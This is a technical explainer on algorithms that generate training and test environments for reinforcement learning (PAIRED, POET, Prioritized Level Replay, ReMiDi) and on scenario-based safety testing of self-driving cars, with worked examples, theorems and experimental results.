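# Automatic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning and for Testing Self-Driving Cars

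## What it means to let an algorithm design the environment

In automatic environment design, an algorithm, rather than a human designer, invents the situations in which a learning system trains or is tested. The methods belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Engineers in the self-driving industry use similar methods to generate dangerous traffic in simulation. Whether the invented situation is a maze for a simulated robot or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, it must be one that a good enough system could handle, and it must resemble something the finished system will meet.

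### Learning from levels

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) uses a small maze game. At each step the learning program, called the agent, receives an observation, here the 9-by-9 patch of cells around its position, and chooses an action, here a move to a neighbouring empty cell. Reaching the goal earns a fixed reward and ends the attempt. If the agent hasn't reached the goal after 500 steps, the attempt ends with no reward. The policy is the rule, in practice a neural network, that turns observations into actions. With an untrained policy, the agent moves more or less at random and occasionally reaches the goal. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to make the moves that led to the reward more likely.

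Training increases the sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A reward r at step t contributes γ^t × r, where γ is a number slightly below one. Cobbe and colleagues set γ to 0.999, so a goal reached after 50 steps contributes 95% of its reward and one reached after 500 steps only 61%. The agent therefore comes to favour short routes, although nobody programmed that preference.

Each maze is a level, meaning one fully specified environment. Agents trained on a small number of levels do worse on new ones. In CoinRun, a platform game by the same team, a character runs from the left edge of the level to a coin on the right, past obstacles that kill on contact. The team trained agents on sets ranging from 100 levels to an unlimited supply, then tested them on new levels from the same generator. Agents trained on 100 levels collected the coin in 99% of attempts on those levels and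 67% of attempts on new ones. With a larger network, the score on new levels was 80% after training on 500 levels, 96% after 4,000 and 98% with an unlimited supply. Agents needed more levels to generalize in mazes. After training on 1,000 mazes, they solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, and the gap closed only at around 128,000 mazes.

Agents do badly on new levels because they memorise the ones they trained on. A network can store what to do at each recognisable spot in a hundred levels, and the reward is the same whether the agent has learned to read obstacles or memorised the levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports the same problem beyond CoinRun, with heavy overfitting in most of its games after training on 500 levels of each. Techniques borrowed from other parts of machine learning, such as adding noise to the images or to the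 agent's actions, narrowed the gap between performance on training levels and on new ones in CoinRun, but agents still needed more levels. A person can draw perhaps a few hundred levels by hand, but even a toy game needs thousands, so somebody has to write a program that makes them.

### Free parameters and random levels

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named this programming problem and stated it formally. The developer supplies an environment in which the rules of movement and the reward are fixed but other features are left open. These open features are the free parameters, written θ. In a maze, θ can list the positions of the walls and the goal, and setting every value produces a level. θ may also vary over time, as when a simulator pushes a robot with a different force at each step. An environment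 generator is a function Λ that takes the agent's current policy π and returns a probability distribution over settings of θ. Unsupervised environment design, or UED, is the task of choosing Λ so that an agent trained on its levels copes well with many others.

The simplest choice is domain randomisation, in which Λ(π) is the uniform distribution over all settings of θ. The program draws wall positions at random, trains the agent on the result, and draws again. This sampling takes almost no computation and has worked in robotics. The good CoinRun scores with unlimited levels also came from random sampling. But the distribution does not depend on the policy π, and uniform sampling rarely produces structured environments.

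Random generation seldom produces even the most basic element of a maze, a wall that spans the grid with a single gap. If each cell of a 10-by-10 grid is a wall with probability one quarter, such a wall fills some row in about one level in 3,500. Two appear in the same level about once in 27 million. Nearly all other levels are scattered clutter that an agent can cross without learning to search for an opening. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) notes that as the space of possible environments grows, the chance of hitting a useful one at random can fall combinatorially. In its racing example, randomly drawn circuits have few sharp turns, while circuits that people design, like the Nürburgring, have many.

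This weakness depends heavily on what the developer chose as θ. Cobbe and colleagues also used random mazes, but they generated them with Kruskal's algorithm, a standard procedure that always produces a proper maze. Random sampling was enough there because a human had already built the structure into the generator. Domain randomisation struggles when θ consists of low-level parameters, such as single wall cells, and nothing in the program defines a corridor.

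The level generator also doesn't adapt to the agent's progress, and this flaw is harder to design away. Beginners and experts get levels from the same distribution, so beginners waste time on levels far too hard for them and experts on levels they solved long ago. A result from a larger version of CoinRun, with coins scattered over many platforms, suggests how much the mix of levels matters. Agents trained on 1,600 levels averaged a score of 10.4 on those levels, while agents trained on an unlimited supply averaged 16.0, even though more variety usually makes training data harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the improvement to an implicit curriculum, in which skills that carry over between levels raise the score on all of them. They also noted that matching difficulty to the agent's current skill would make training more efficient, but left this out of their experiments for simplicity.

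*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) had tried this in arcade games, raising the difficulty of generated levels as the agent improved. Training on generated levels stopped agents from memorising particular levels, but they could then overfit to the generator, becoming good at the sort of level it tends to produce. For any method of this kind, success on new levels from the same generator is therefore weak evidence that an agent will succeed on levels from anywhere else.

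### A good test can be a poor lesson

An environment generator used for training should produce levels from which the agent learns, while one used for testing should produce situations in which a finished system fails, so that engineers can fix the system or decide not to release it.

Suppose an agent that has only learned to cross small mazes is put in a 25-by-25 maze with the goal at the end of one long winding route. This is an excellent level for a tester, because the agent fails where a better agent would succeed. It is close to useless for training, because the agent wanders for 500 steps on every attempt without receiving any reward, so the training algorithm has no successful moves to reinforce. The agent would learn far more from a small maze that it solves on half its attempts, though that maze would interest a tester much less.

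Rewarding a generator whenever the agent fails works poorly for both training and testing because, as Dennis and colleagues point out, the generator can earn that reward by walling off the goal. The agent can't learn from a sealed maze, and its failure there isn't evidence against it, since no policy could have done better. The same problem arises in driving when a simulated pedestrian appears a metre in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Dennis and colleagues proposed rewarding the generator instead for regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's own, which is zero on an impossible level.

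Generating environments for training differs from generating them for testing, even when impossible levels are excluded. A training generator has to adapt to an agent that keeps changing, while a testing generator can focus on one fixed system. Testers also need to know how often a failure would happen in ordinary use, which rarely comes up in training.

### The vocabulary of driving tests

In driving, the frozen system is the system under test, which is the software whose failures the engineers are looking for. They generate scenarios, which are driving situations that unfold over time, each with its road, road users, weather and signals. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*, found that researchers most often sort scenarios into functional, logical and concrete ones. A functional scenario is a description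 in words, such as "a car cuts in on the motorway". A logical scenario adds ranges for the speeds and distances, and a concrete scenario fixes every value. In environment design terms, a logical scenario is an environment with free parameters and a concrete scenario is a level.

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driving system has approval to operate. It limits which scenarios count. If a robotaxi service shuts down in freezing weather, a skid on black ice does not count as a failure for it, but continuing to drive into the ice would. An edge case is a rare situation that a driving system may handle badly, or a rare combination of ordinary conditions. For example, low sun, a wet road and a cyclist are each common, but years of recordings may not include all three at one junction.

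Engineers can test against such a situation by replaying a recording, but the replay becomes unrealistic as soon as the software does anything the original driver did not. If the tested car brakes earlier, the recorded car behind it keeps to its old path and hits it, causing a crash that is only an artefact of the replay. In closed-loop simulation, the other road users respond to the tested car, so the outcome is meaningful provided they respond as people would.

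### Why driving more miles is not enough

Until about 2017, according to Zhou and colleagues, developers tested self-driving cars mainly by driving them many miles on real roads. The most influential argument for changing this was a short calculation by Kalra and Paddock in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation.

Suppose a fleet has a chance F of a fatal failure in any mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − F)^n, which is about e^(−Fn) when F is small. We can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than F if the fleet has driven n miles without a fatal failure, and a fleet with rate F would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−Fn) to 0.05 gives Fn = ln 20 ≈ 3. So after n miles with no fatal failures, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

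American drivers in 2013 caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate, or 2.996 to be exact, gives 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. One death on the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. And this shows only that the cars are probably no worse than people. Stronger conclusions cost far more, as the figures of Kalra and Paddock show:

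| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, after no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

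The human rate has changed little. TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, estimates 1.02 for the first half of 2026 in a November 2026 press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. At that rate, the requirement becomes 294 million miles.

The fleets have grown a great deal. The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about the distance that looked out of reach ten years earlier. Waymo still considers this too little for a statistically significant result on deaths, and does not report fatal crashes as a separate category. The total also covers many successive versions of the software, so only some of those miles are evidence about the version now on the road. The national rate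 is an imperfect comparison too, because it includes motorways and motorcycles. The larger problem is that Waymo gathered those miles by carrying passengers, after deciding that the cars were safe enough to carry them, whereas a developer needs the evidence before making that decision.

This is the main reason to generate scenarios. Nearly all of those 275 million miles are uneventful, and a simulator can skip them and run the dangerous seconds thousands of times in a night. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation and scenario testing to supplement road miles, but warned that uncertainty would remain. A program has to invent the dangerous seconds because recordings of ordinary driving contain hardly any of the events that matter most for safety, a problem that Liu and Feng, cited by Zhou and colleagues, call the "curse of rarity."

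Because the generator picks scenarios for their danger, ten crashes in a thousand of them do not imply a 1% crash rate on real roads. To estimate that rate, engineers have to weight each scenario by how often it would occur in normal traffic, a technique called importance sampling. They also have to show that the simulated car and its surroundings behave like real ones before the result can be strong evidence in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

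## PAIRED: an environment generator rewarded for the learner's regret

Minimax training rewards a generator for the agent's failures, so the generator tries to minimise the score that the agent tries to maximise. This pushes the generator towards impossible levels. To reward it for regret instead, Dennis and colleagues needed a way to estimate the best achievable score. Their algorithm, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), sends a second agent into the same levels and rewards the generator only when the second agent outscores the first.

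### How a round of training works

PAIRED trains three neural networks together. The protagonist is the agent the developer wants. The antagonist is a second agent that receives the same kinds of observations and can take the same actions. The generator builds the levels that both agents attempt.

In the maze version, the generator works on a grid of 13 by 13 free cells. It places the agent, then the goal, and then up to 50 wall blocks, one per turn. A block placed on an occupied cell has no effect, so the finished maze can hold fewer than 50. The generator also receives a new list of random numbers for each maze, which lets it vary its designs. The two agents see only a 5-by-5 patch of the grid and the direction they are facing.

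Each round then runs as follows:

1. The generator builds a level θ.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each make several attempts at it.
3. The program estimates the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's mean score: regret ≈ max U(antagonist) − mean U(protagonist), where U is the score of an attempt.
4. The generator and the antagonist both receive this number as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm updates all three networks.

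The generator gets no reward if it walls off the goal, because both agents score zero, and almost none for a maze that both agents solve quickly. According to Dennis and colleagues, using the antagonist's best attempt instead of its average made the reward less noisy. But it also means the generator still gets some reward for a maze that both agents solve half the time, even though neither agent is better.

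In a variant of step 4, the two agents learn from the ordinary maze reward and only the generator learns from regret. These agents learned to solve longer mazes than agents trained on regret, probably because regret depends partly on the other agent's luck, which an agent can neither see nor control. The test scores below, however, come from agents trained on regret.

The levels get harder over time because the maze reward is higher for faster solutions. An agent that reaches the goal at step M, out of a limit of T steps, scores 1 − 0.9 × M/T. With a limit of 250 steps, an antagonist that reaches the goal in 25 steps scores 0.91, and one that takes 200 steps scores 0.28. If the protagonist fails in both cases, the generator's reward is about three times as large for the shorter maze. The generator therefore does best by finding the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist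 learns to solve that maze, the regret disappears, and the generator has to find a harder one.

### Average, worst case or regret

Dennis and colleagues point out that each way of generating levels matches an old rule for making decisions without knowing the probabilities. Domain randomisation follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats every case as equally likely and maximises the average. Minimax training follows Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which judges a choice by its worst outcome. PAIRED follows the minimax-regret rule of the statistician Leonard Savage, which picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

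argmin over π of max over θ of [best possible score on θ − score of π on θ]

The rules can disagree even with only three levels and two policies:

| | Easy level | Hard level | Impossible level | Average score | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 10 | 6 | 0 | | | |
| Policy A | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Policy B | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3.7 | 0 | 3 |

A has the higher average score. Both policies have a worst score of zero because no policy can score on the impossible level, so that one level makes the maximin rule useless for choosing between them. A's regret is 4 points on the hard level, while B's highest regret is 3 points, on the easy level, so B is the choice under minimax regret.

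B scores 3 points less than A on the easy level and 2 points more on the hard one, so a developer who knew that nine levels in ten would be easy should prefer A. Minimax regret makes sense when nobody knows how often each level will come up. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that unsupervised environment design may be unnecessary where the designer can model the test conditions accurately, as in many games.

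A high average score can also hide a rare but serious failure. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese nearly always lay in the top-left corner. A mouse that ignores the cheese and runs to the corner scores almost perfectly on average. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The researchers proved that if the share of levels with the cheese elsewhere is no larger than the training's margin of error, ε, a policy of running to the corner can still be within ε of the best average score. By contrast, a policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum stays within ε of the best possible score on any mix of the levels, provided it can see the whole level.

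Their experiments used later regret-based methods, which select or edit levels and have no antagonist. With domain randomisation, agents learned to run to the corner unless roughly 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere, whereas 1% was enough with the regret-based methods. This advantage depended on accurate regret estimates. In a harder game with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than random sampling because its estimates were biased.

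### What the two theorems guarantee

Dennis and colleagues' first theorem shows that every minimax-regret policy succeeds on every solvable level (one where success is possible) if two conditions hold. The first is that every score is either a success, between S_min and S_max, or a failure, between F_min and F_max, and the gap between the two classes, S_min − F_max, is wider than the spread of scores within either class. The second is that some single policy succeeds on every solvable level.

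To prove this, let C be the gap. On any level, the policy that succeeds on every solvable level has a score in the same class as the best possible score, so its regret is below C. A policy that fails a solvable level has a regret of at least C there, so it cannot have the smallest maximum regret.

Neither averaging nor maximin has this property. In one of the paper's examples, there are five levels, and a score of 75 or more is a success. One policy scores 75 on every level. Five others each score 0 on one level, different for each policy, and 100 on the other four. Each of these five averages 80, so averaging picks one of them over the policy that succeeds on every level. In another example, one policy scores 0 on both of two levels, and another scores 100 on one and −1 on the other. Maximin picks the first policy, which never succeeds.

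The maze reward does not satisfy the theorem's conditions. A success earns between 0.1 and nearly 1 and a failure earns 0, so the spread among successes, about 0.9, is far wider than the gap of 0.1 between the worst success and a failure. In principle, a minimax-regret policy could fail to solve a maze whose shortest route takes nearly all the permitted steps, because it would lose only about 0.1. A flat, undiscounted reward for reaching the goal would satisfy the conditions but would also remove the speed bonus that steers the generator towards easy mazes first.

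The second theorem concerns whether PAIRED arrives at such a policy. It assumes that the three networks are in Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. It also assumes that the generator and the antagonist are jointly making the best possible response to the protagonist. Under these assumptions,

π_P ∈ argmin over π of max over (π_A, θ) of [U_θ(π_A) − U_θ(π)]

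where π_P and π_A are the policies of the protagonist and the antagonist. In words, the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy. The proof treats the generator and the antagonist as a single player, which leaves an ordinary two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

The word "jointly" matters because the generator and the antagonist may be able to gain only by changing together. If the generator builds only simple mazes and both agents solve them equally well, the antagonist gains nothing by learning to solve hard mazes, because it never meets one. The generator gains nothing by building a hard maze, because the antagonist would fail it too. This is a Nash equilibrium, since neither can gain by changing alone. In this case, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which means little if the antagonist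 is poor.

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Dennis and colleagues objected that the algorithm seemed to work only when the generator and antagonist coordinate. The paper's experiments partly support this. In two variants, the role of antagonist passed to whichever agent was currently doing best, so the generator had no fixed partner. Both variants still solved some difficult mazes but did worse than standard PAIRED.

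### Why training may never reach equilibrium

Both theorems describe an end state that training is not guaranteed to reach. If two rock-paper-scissors players always switch to whatever beats the other's last move, they will cycle through the moves forever, and networks that keep adapting to one another can cycle in a similar way.

In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) consider PAIRED unlikely to reach an equilibrium in practice. The original analysis has each agent choose from a finite list of deterministic policies, but training actually adjusts the weights of neural networks. As those weights change, the score has many separate peaks and valleys for both sides, which makes the problem nonconvex-nonconcave. No general method is known for reaching an equilibrium in such problems.

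Their alternative, NCC, replaces the generator network with a set of levels and learns only the probability of picking each one, with a bonus for spreading the probabilities out. The probabilities also change much faster than the agent does. Monette and colleagues proved that, with these changes, the agent's policy at some point in training comes as close as desired to a local optimum, one that small adjustments cannot improve. A local optimum is a weaker result than the minimax-regret policy of the second theorem, but training is proven to approach it. The version they ran departs from the proof's assumptions, for example by swapping new levels into the set. In small mazes, where they could calculate regret exactly, it did better than the other methods on the hardest solvable levels.

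### The maze and hopper experiments

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with minimax training and domain randomisation in mazes. They trained agents with each method from five random starting points (seeds), then gave each agent ten attempts at each test maze, with no further training. The two hardest tests were hand-designed mazes called Labyrinth and Maze, whose routes are much longer than those through randomly scattered blocks. PAIRED agents solved Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and Maze in 18%. Minimax agents solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and domain randomisation agents never solved either maze.

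The difference is large, but each percentage comes from only fifty attempts by five trained networks, so 18% is nine successes. Dennis and colleagues also chose the settings for these tests by trying them on validation mazes that included a different labyrinth and a different maze. Although the agents had never seen the test mazes, the researchers knew what kind of maze to prepare them for. Training was also long, at 3 billion steps according to Jiang, against 250 million in the thesis's own maze comparisons.

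During training, the mazes that PAIRED's agents could solve had longer and longer routes, while the routes under the other two methods stayed about the same length. This may explain why PAIRED did better. The result depended on how the generator placed its blocks. In an alternative design, the generator went through the grid cell by cell and chose what to put in each, and the solved routes averaged about 2 steps instead of about 15. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained generator of this type builds mostly impossible mazes. Both agents would then score zero on nearly every maze, and the generator would get no signal about which changes would help.

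The second experiment used the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop forward. The free parameters are extra forces on the robot's joints, which the generator sets at every time step. Dennis and colleagues raised the generator's strength from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 rounds of training. At full strength, the minimax generator made hopping impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there. The PAIRED generator had the same strength, but it could earn reward only if the antagonist coped with the same forces, so the task remained feasible. The PAIRED agents also performed better when the researchers later changed the robot's mass and the friction of the ground.

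### When one of the two agents falls behind

The regret estimate is accurate only when the antagonist's score is close to the best possible. If the best possible score on a maze is 0.9, the antagonist gets 0.4 and the protagonist gets 0.3, the true regret is 0.6, but the generator receives a reward of only 0.1. If the antagonist cannot solve the maze, the generator gets no reward, just as if it had walled off the goal. Another NeurIPS reviewer made this objection in 2020, noting that there is little reason to expect the antagonist to outperform the protagonist.

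PAIRED can also fail when the protagonist falls behind the antagonist. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained PAIRED on a racing game in which the generator sets 12 points that define a track. The antagonist improved faster early on, so the generator could get regret from very simple tracks. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still could not drive simple round tracks that the antagonist handled easily. In mazes, the problem was that the generator settled on a narrow range of designs.

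Mediratta and colleagues tried two main remedies. One is behaviour cloning, in which an agent learns by copying another's choices. They added a penalty to the protagonist's training that grows as its action probabilities move away from the antagonist's. In the two-way version the antagonist copies the protagonist as well, which can help an antagonist that lags. The other remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping choices varied, which they gave to the generator and both agents. They tested the results on 12 mazes after training on mazes of 25 blocks, with five seeds and 100 attempts per seed:

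| Method | Labyrinth | Maze | Mean of 12 test mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 27% | 0% | 24% |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus | 28% | 11% | 45% |
| PAIRED with one-way cloning | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| PAIRED with two-way cloning | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| PAIRED with one-way cloning and entropy bonus | 77% | 26% | 59% |
| PAIRED with two-way cloning and entropy bonus | 19% | 7% | 39% |
| Robust Prioritized Level Replay, which selects from random mazes | 66% | 40% | 64% |

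Cloning on its own made PAIRED worse, possibly because copying makes the two agents alike and the generator is rewarded for the difference between them. The entropy bonus accounted for much of the improvement, and cloning helped only when combined with it. The best combination also depended on the task. In the racing game, two-way cloning with the bonus performed best and beat level replay, while in mazes of up to 60 blocks the bonus alone was the best addition. PAIRED can be competitive with these changes, but a developer with a new task would have to find the right combination by experiment.

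Part of the difficulty is that the generator makes dozens of decisions before it receives a single reward, and that reward doesn't show which block made a maze good. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found that a generator which lays out the whole maze in advance did substantially worse than every other method they tried. Their own generator, DEGen, builds each part of the maze only when the agent first sees it, so the program can reward each part for what happened there. DEGen matched the methods that select from random mazes on 13-by-13 grids. It beat them on 17-by-17 and 21-by-21 grids where the agent had to find a key and unlock a door, though training took about four times as long.

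DEGen has no antagonist. Mead and colleagues estimate regret from the protagonist's own predictions of its future score, looking for points where it did worse than predicted. These predictions can be too optimistic in an impossible maze, so DEGen gives a score of zero to any maze the protagonist has never solved. This excludes impossible mazes, but also solvable ones that are still too hard for the protagonist. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model writes the environments as code, replaces the antagonist with a copy of the agent and gives that copy a hint.

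### Regret that no training can remove

Even a perfect measure of regret would leave a problem, because some regret is irreducible. Suppose a corridor ends in a T-junction, with the goal on the left in one level and on the right in another, and the agent cannot see which level it is in. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong one −1. An agent that knew the level could always score 1. An agent that turns left with probability q has a regret of 2(1 − q) on the first level and 2q on the second. The larger of these is smallest when q is one half, where both equal 1, so no amount of training can bring the agent's worst-case regret below 1.

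If the generator can also produce ordinary mazes, where the best score is 0.9 and failure scores 0, the regret on them can never exceed 0.9. A generator that maximizes regret will therefore keep choosing T-junctions after the agent has learned all it can from them, and the agent may hardly ever see an ordinary maze. The minimax-regret rule does not count this as a fault, because a policy's largest regret is 1 whether it fails every ordinary maze or solves them all. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this problem regret stagnation.

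Their remedy, an algorithm called ReMiDi, trains in stages. The first stage is ordinary regret-based training, which in this example would concentrate on the T-junctions. ReMiDi then fixes how the agent behaves after every sequence of observations and actions that could occur on those levels. A new generator chooses only from the remaining levels, and the agent learns only from sequences that could not have occurred on the earlier ones. The process then repeats. Beukman and colleagues proved that if each stage reaches equilibrium, the agent keeps its original minimax-regret guarantee, and its largest regret on the remaining levels never increases from one stage to the next.

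A game with 64 levers shows the effect. One lever is correct, and on some levels the agent can see which. On the others it has to guess, and the rewards and penalties are ten times as large. A standard regret-based method trained almost entirely on the guessing levels. It learned to guess, which is the best any agent can do on those levels, but it failed on the levels where the correct lever was visible. ReMiDi guessed equally well and chose correctly every time when it could see the answer. In another test, which mixed normal walking with an unguessable task, a simulated four-legged robot averaged a score of 257 when trained with ReMiDi and −50 when trained with the standard method.

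ReMiDi requires checking whether a given history could have come from an earlier level. Beukman and colleagues could calculate this exactly in their test environments, but doing so may be impractical elsewhere. They also designed their experiments to contain a lot of irreducible regret, and say that stagnation had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. Stagnation can't occur when one policy does well on every level, and the rough regret estimates in common use happen to reduce it. More accurate estimates would help when the antagonist is weak, but could therefore make stagnation more common.

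## POET, Prioritized Level Replay and ACCEL: finding and editing useful levels

PAIRED trains a network to build levels, and several of its failures occur because that network is hard to train. The alternative is to search for levels by drawing them at random or making small changes to existing ones, trying the agent on each, and keeping those that look useful. This requires no trained generator, but it does require a quick way to tell which levels are worth keeping.

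### POET: a population of obstacle courses

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) trained simulated two-legged robots to walk across obstacle courses. A robot earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the far end with at least 230 points. For each course, a short list of numbers sets the range of stump heights, the range of gap widths, the height and number of stairs, and the roughness of the ground. A random seed fixes the exact layout.

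POET keeps up to 20 courses at a time, each with its own walker. It starts with one flat course and an untrained walker, and then repeats three operations:

1. **Mutation.** Any course on which the walker scores at least 200 can produce new ones. The program copies the course, raises or lowers some of its numbers by a small step, and gives the new course a copy of the old walker. It discards the course if this walker scores below 50 or above 300. Among the rest, it prefers courses whose numbers differ most from those of all earlier courses.
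2. **Training.** Each walker practises on its own course. The program tries 512 random variations of the walker's network and shifts the network towards those that scored well, a method called evolution strategies.
3. **Transfer.** The program tries every walker on every other course, both as it is and after one training step there. If a visitor beats the resident walker, a copy of the visitor takes its place.

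POET uses the lower limit of 50 points to guard against impossible courses. A walker that scores 50 has covered some ground, which suggests that training could take it further but doesn't prove that any walker could finish the course. Wang and colleagues chose both limits by hand for this game, so a game with a different scoring system would need new ones.

Transfer mattered a great deal. On flat ground, one walker learned to shuffle along without standing up fully. A copy of it on a course with small stumps kept stumbling, and over several hundred rounds it learned to stand and jump. In round 1,175, POET moved the standing walker back to the flat course, where it replaced the original. With equal training, the standing walker reached 349 points and the shuffling one 309. Across three long runs, the transferred walker replaced the existing one in about half of the roughly 19,000 transfer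 trials in each run. When Wang and colleagues switched transfer off, POET solved no courses in its hardest class, which combines high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground.

The POET paper tested whether the gradual build-up was necessary by training new walkers from scratch on three courses that POET had created and solved. The training method was the same, with five attempts per course and up to 16,000 training steps each. The best scores were 17.9 on the course with wide gaps, 39.6 on the rugged hills and 13.6 on the high stumps, all far below the 230 needed. The walkers had learned to stop at the first serious obstacle, since a walker loses almost no points by standing still but loses 100 by falling.

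A second comparison gave the new walkers a curriculum. The program started with flat ground and made the obstacles a little more like those of one of POET's courses each time the walker scored 200. With as much training as POET had used, this often worked for the mildest of the difficult courses but fell well short of the harder ones. A curriculum that goes straight towards the target course leaves out detours like the one through the stumps.

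Both comparisons favour POET in that they used only courses it had already solved. Users cannot direct POET toward a course of their own choosing, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may never reach such a target. Each run also takes about ten days on 256 processor cores. POET produces a collection of specialist agents, each trained on one course, whereas a developer usually wants a single agent that copes with all of them.

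### Prioritized Level Replay: choosing among random levels

Prioritized Level Replay, or PLR (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020), trains a single agent and changes only which level it plays next. It needs a random generator that can rebuild any level from an identifying number. Before each attempt, the program either generates a new random level or picks one from a buffer, a stored list of earlier levels. After the attempt, it updates the level's score.

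The original PLR scores a level by the average size of the agent's errors in predicting how much reward is still to come, whether the result was better or worse than predicted. The agent's network already makes these predictions during training. The errors are small in mazes that the agent has mastered and in mazes that are far too hard, where it always gets no reward and soon learns to predict none. They are largest in mazes that the agent solves on some attempts and fails on others, so these mazes score highest.

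The chance of replaying level i is

P(i) = (1 − ρ) × (1/rank_i)^(1/β) / Σ_j (1/rank_j)^(1/β) + ρ × (c − C_i) / Σ_j (c − C_j)

The first part favours levels with high scores. The highest score has rank 1, and a smaller β strengthens this preference. The second part favours stale levels, meaning those the agent has not played recently. Here c is the number of attempts so far, and C_i is the attempt at which the agent last played level i. Without the second part, a level could keep a low score measured when the agent played quite differently. The number ρ sets the balance between the two parts.

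With β and ρ both at 0.3, the values used in later maze experiments, the top-ranked level gets about 61% of replays and the second about 6%. Training therefore concentrates on one level until the agent improves there and the level's score drops.

Procgen is a set of 16 games with generated levels, and PLR improved performance on new levels in 10 of them. More recent methods, including *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), still use PLR's replay rule.

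### Positive value loss as a stand-in for regret

The size of the prediction errors is not the same as regret. It can also be high because the agent's results vary a lot, and favouring such levels can push the agent towards erratic behaviour. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, therefore tried scores that come closer to regret. One of them is positive value loss:

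score = (1/T) × Σ_t max(A_t, 0)

A_t = Σ_(k=t to T) (γλ)^(k−t) × δ_k

δ_k = r_k + γV(s_(k+1)) − V(s_k)

Here V(s) is the reward that the network predicts from situation s onwards, r_k is the reward at step k, and T is the length of the attempt. The term δ_k is the surprise at step k, which is the reward received plus the new prediction, minus the old prediction. The total A_t adds up the surprises from step t to the end, with later ones reduced by the usual discount γ and a second discount λ between zero and one. The maximum replaces any negative total with zero.

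Positive value loss is the average amount by which an attempt went better than the network predicted. Suppose the network predicts 0.5 at the start of a maze. If the agent then earns 0.9, the first step adds roughly 0.4 to the sum. If the agent earns nothing, that step adds zero, whereas the original PLR score would count an error of about 0.5.

This measure can stand in for regret because an attempt that beats the prediction shows that a better result is possible. In an impossible maze the agent never earns anything, so the score stays near zero, and no second agent is needed for comparison. But like DEGen's rule, it also gives a low score to solvable mazes that are still too hard for the agent. Jiang and colleagues call the estimate highly biased because it depends on how the agent currently plays. In their own mazes, they used a variant that compares the predictions with the best result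 the agent has achieved on that level.

### Why the robust version trains on less

The original PLR trains the agent on every attempt, including its first attempt at each new random level. Robust PLR uses these first attempts only to score the levels, and trains the agent only on replayed levels. If half the attempts are on new levels, the agent trains on only the other half.

Jiang and colleagues justified this by treating PLR as a game in which the agent faces two sources of levels. With probability p, a level comes from a curator that looks for high regret, and otherwise it comes from the random generator. An agent that trains on both may sacrifice a rare, difficult level to do slightly better on the many random ones. They proved that, at equilibrium, its worst-case regret is within

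2(1 − p)(B⁺ − B⁻)

of the smallest possible, where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible scores. With p at one half, this margin is the whole range of scores, so the guarantee is empty. The danger is real, since they also constructed an example in which an agent trained with p at one half has a worst-case regret of nearly 75% of the maximum score, although 50% is achievable.

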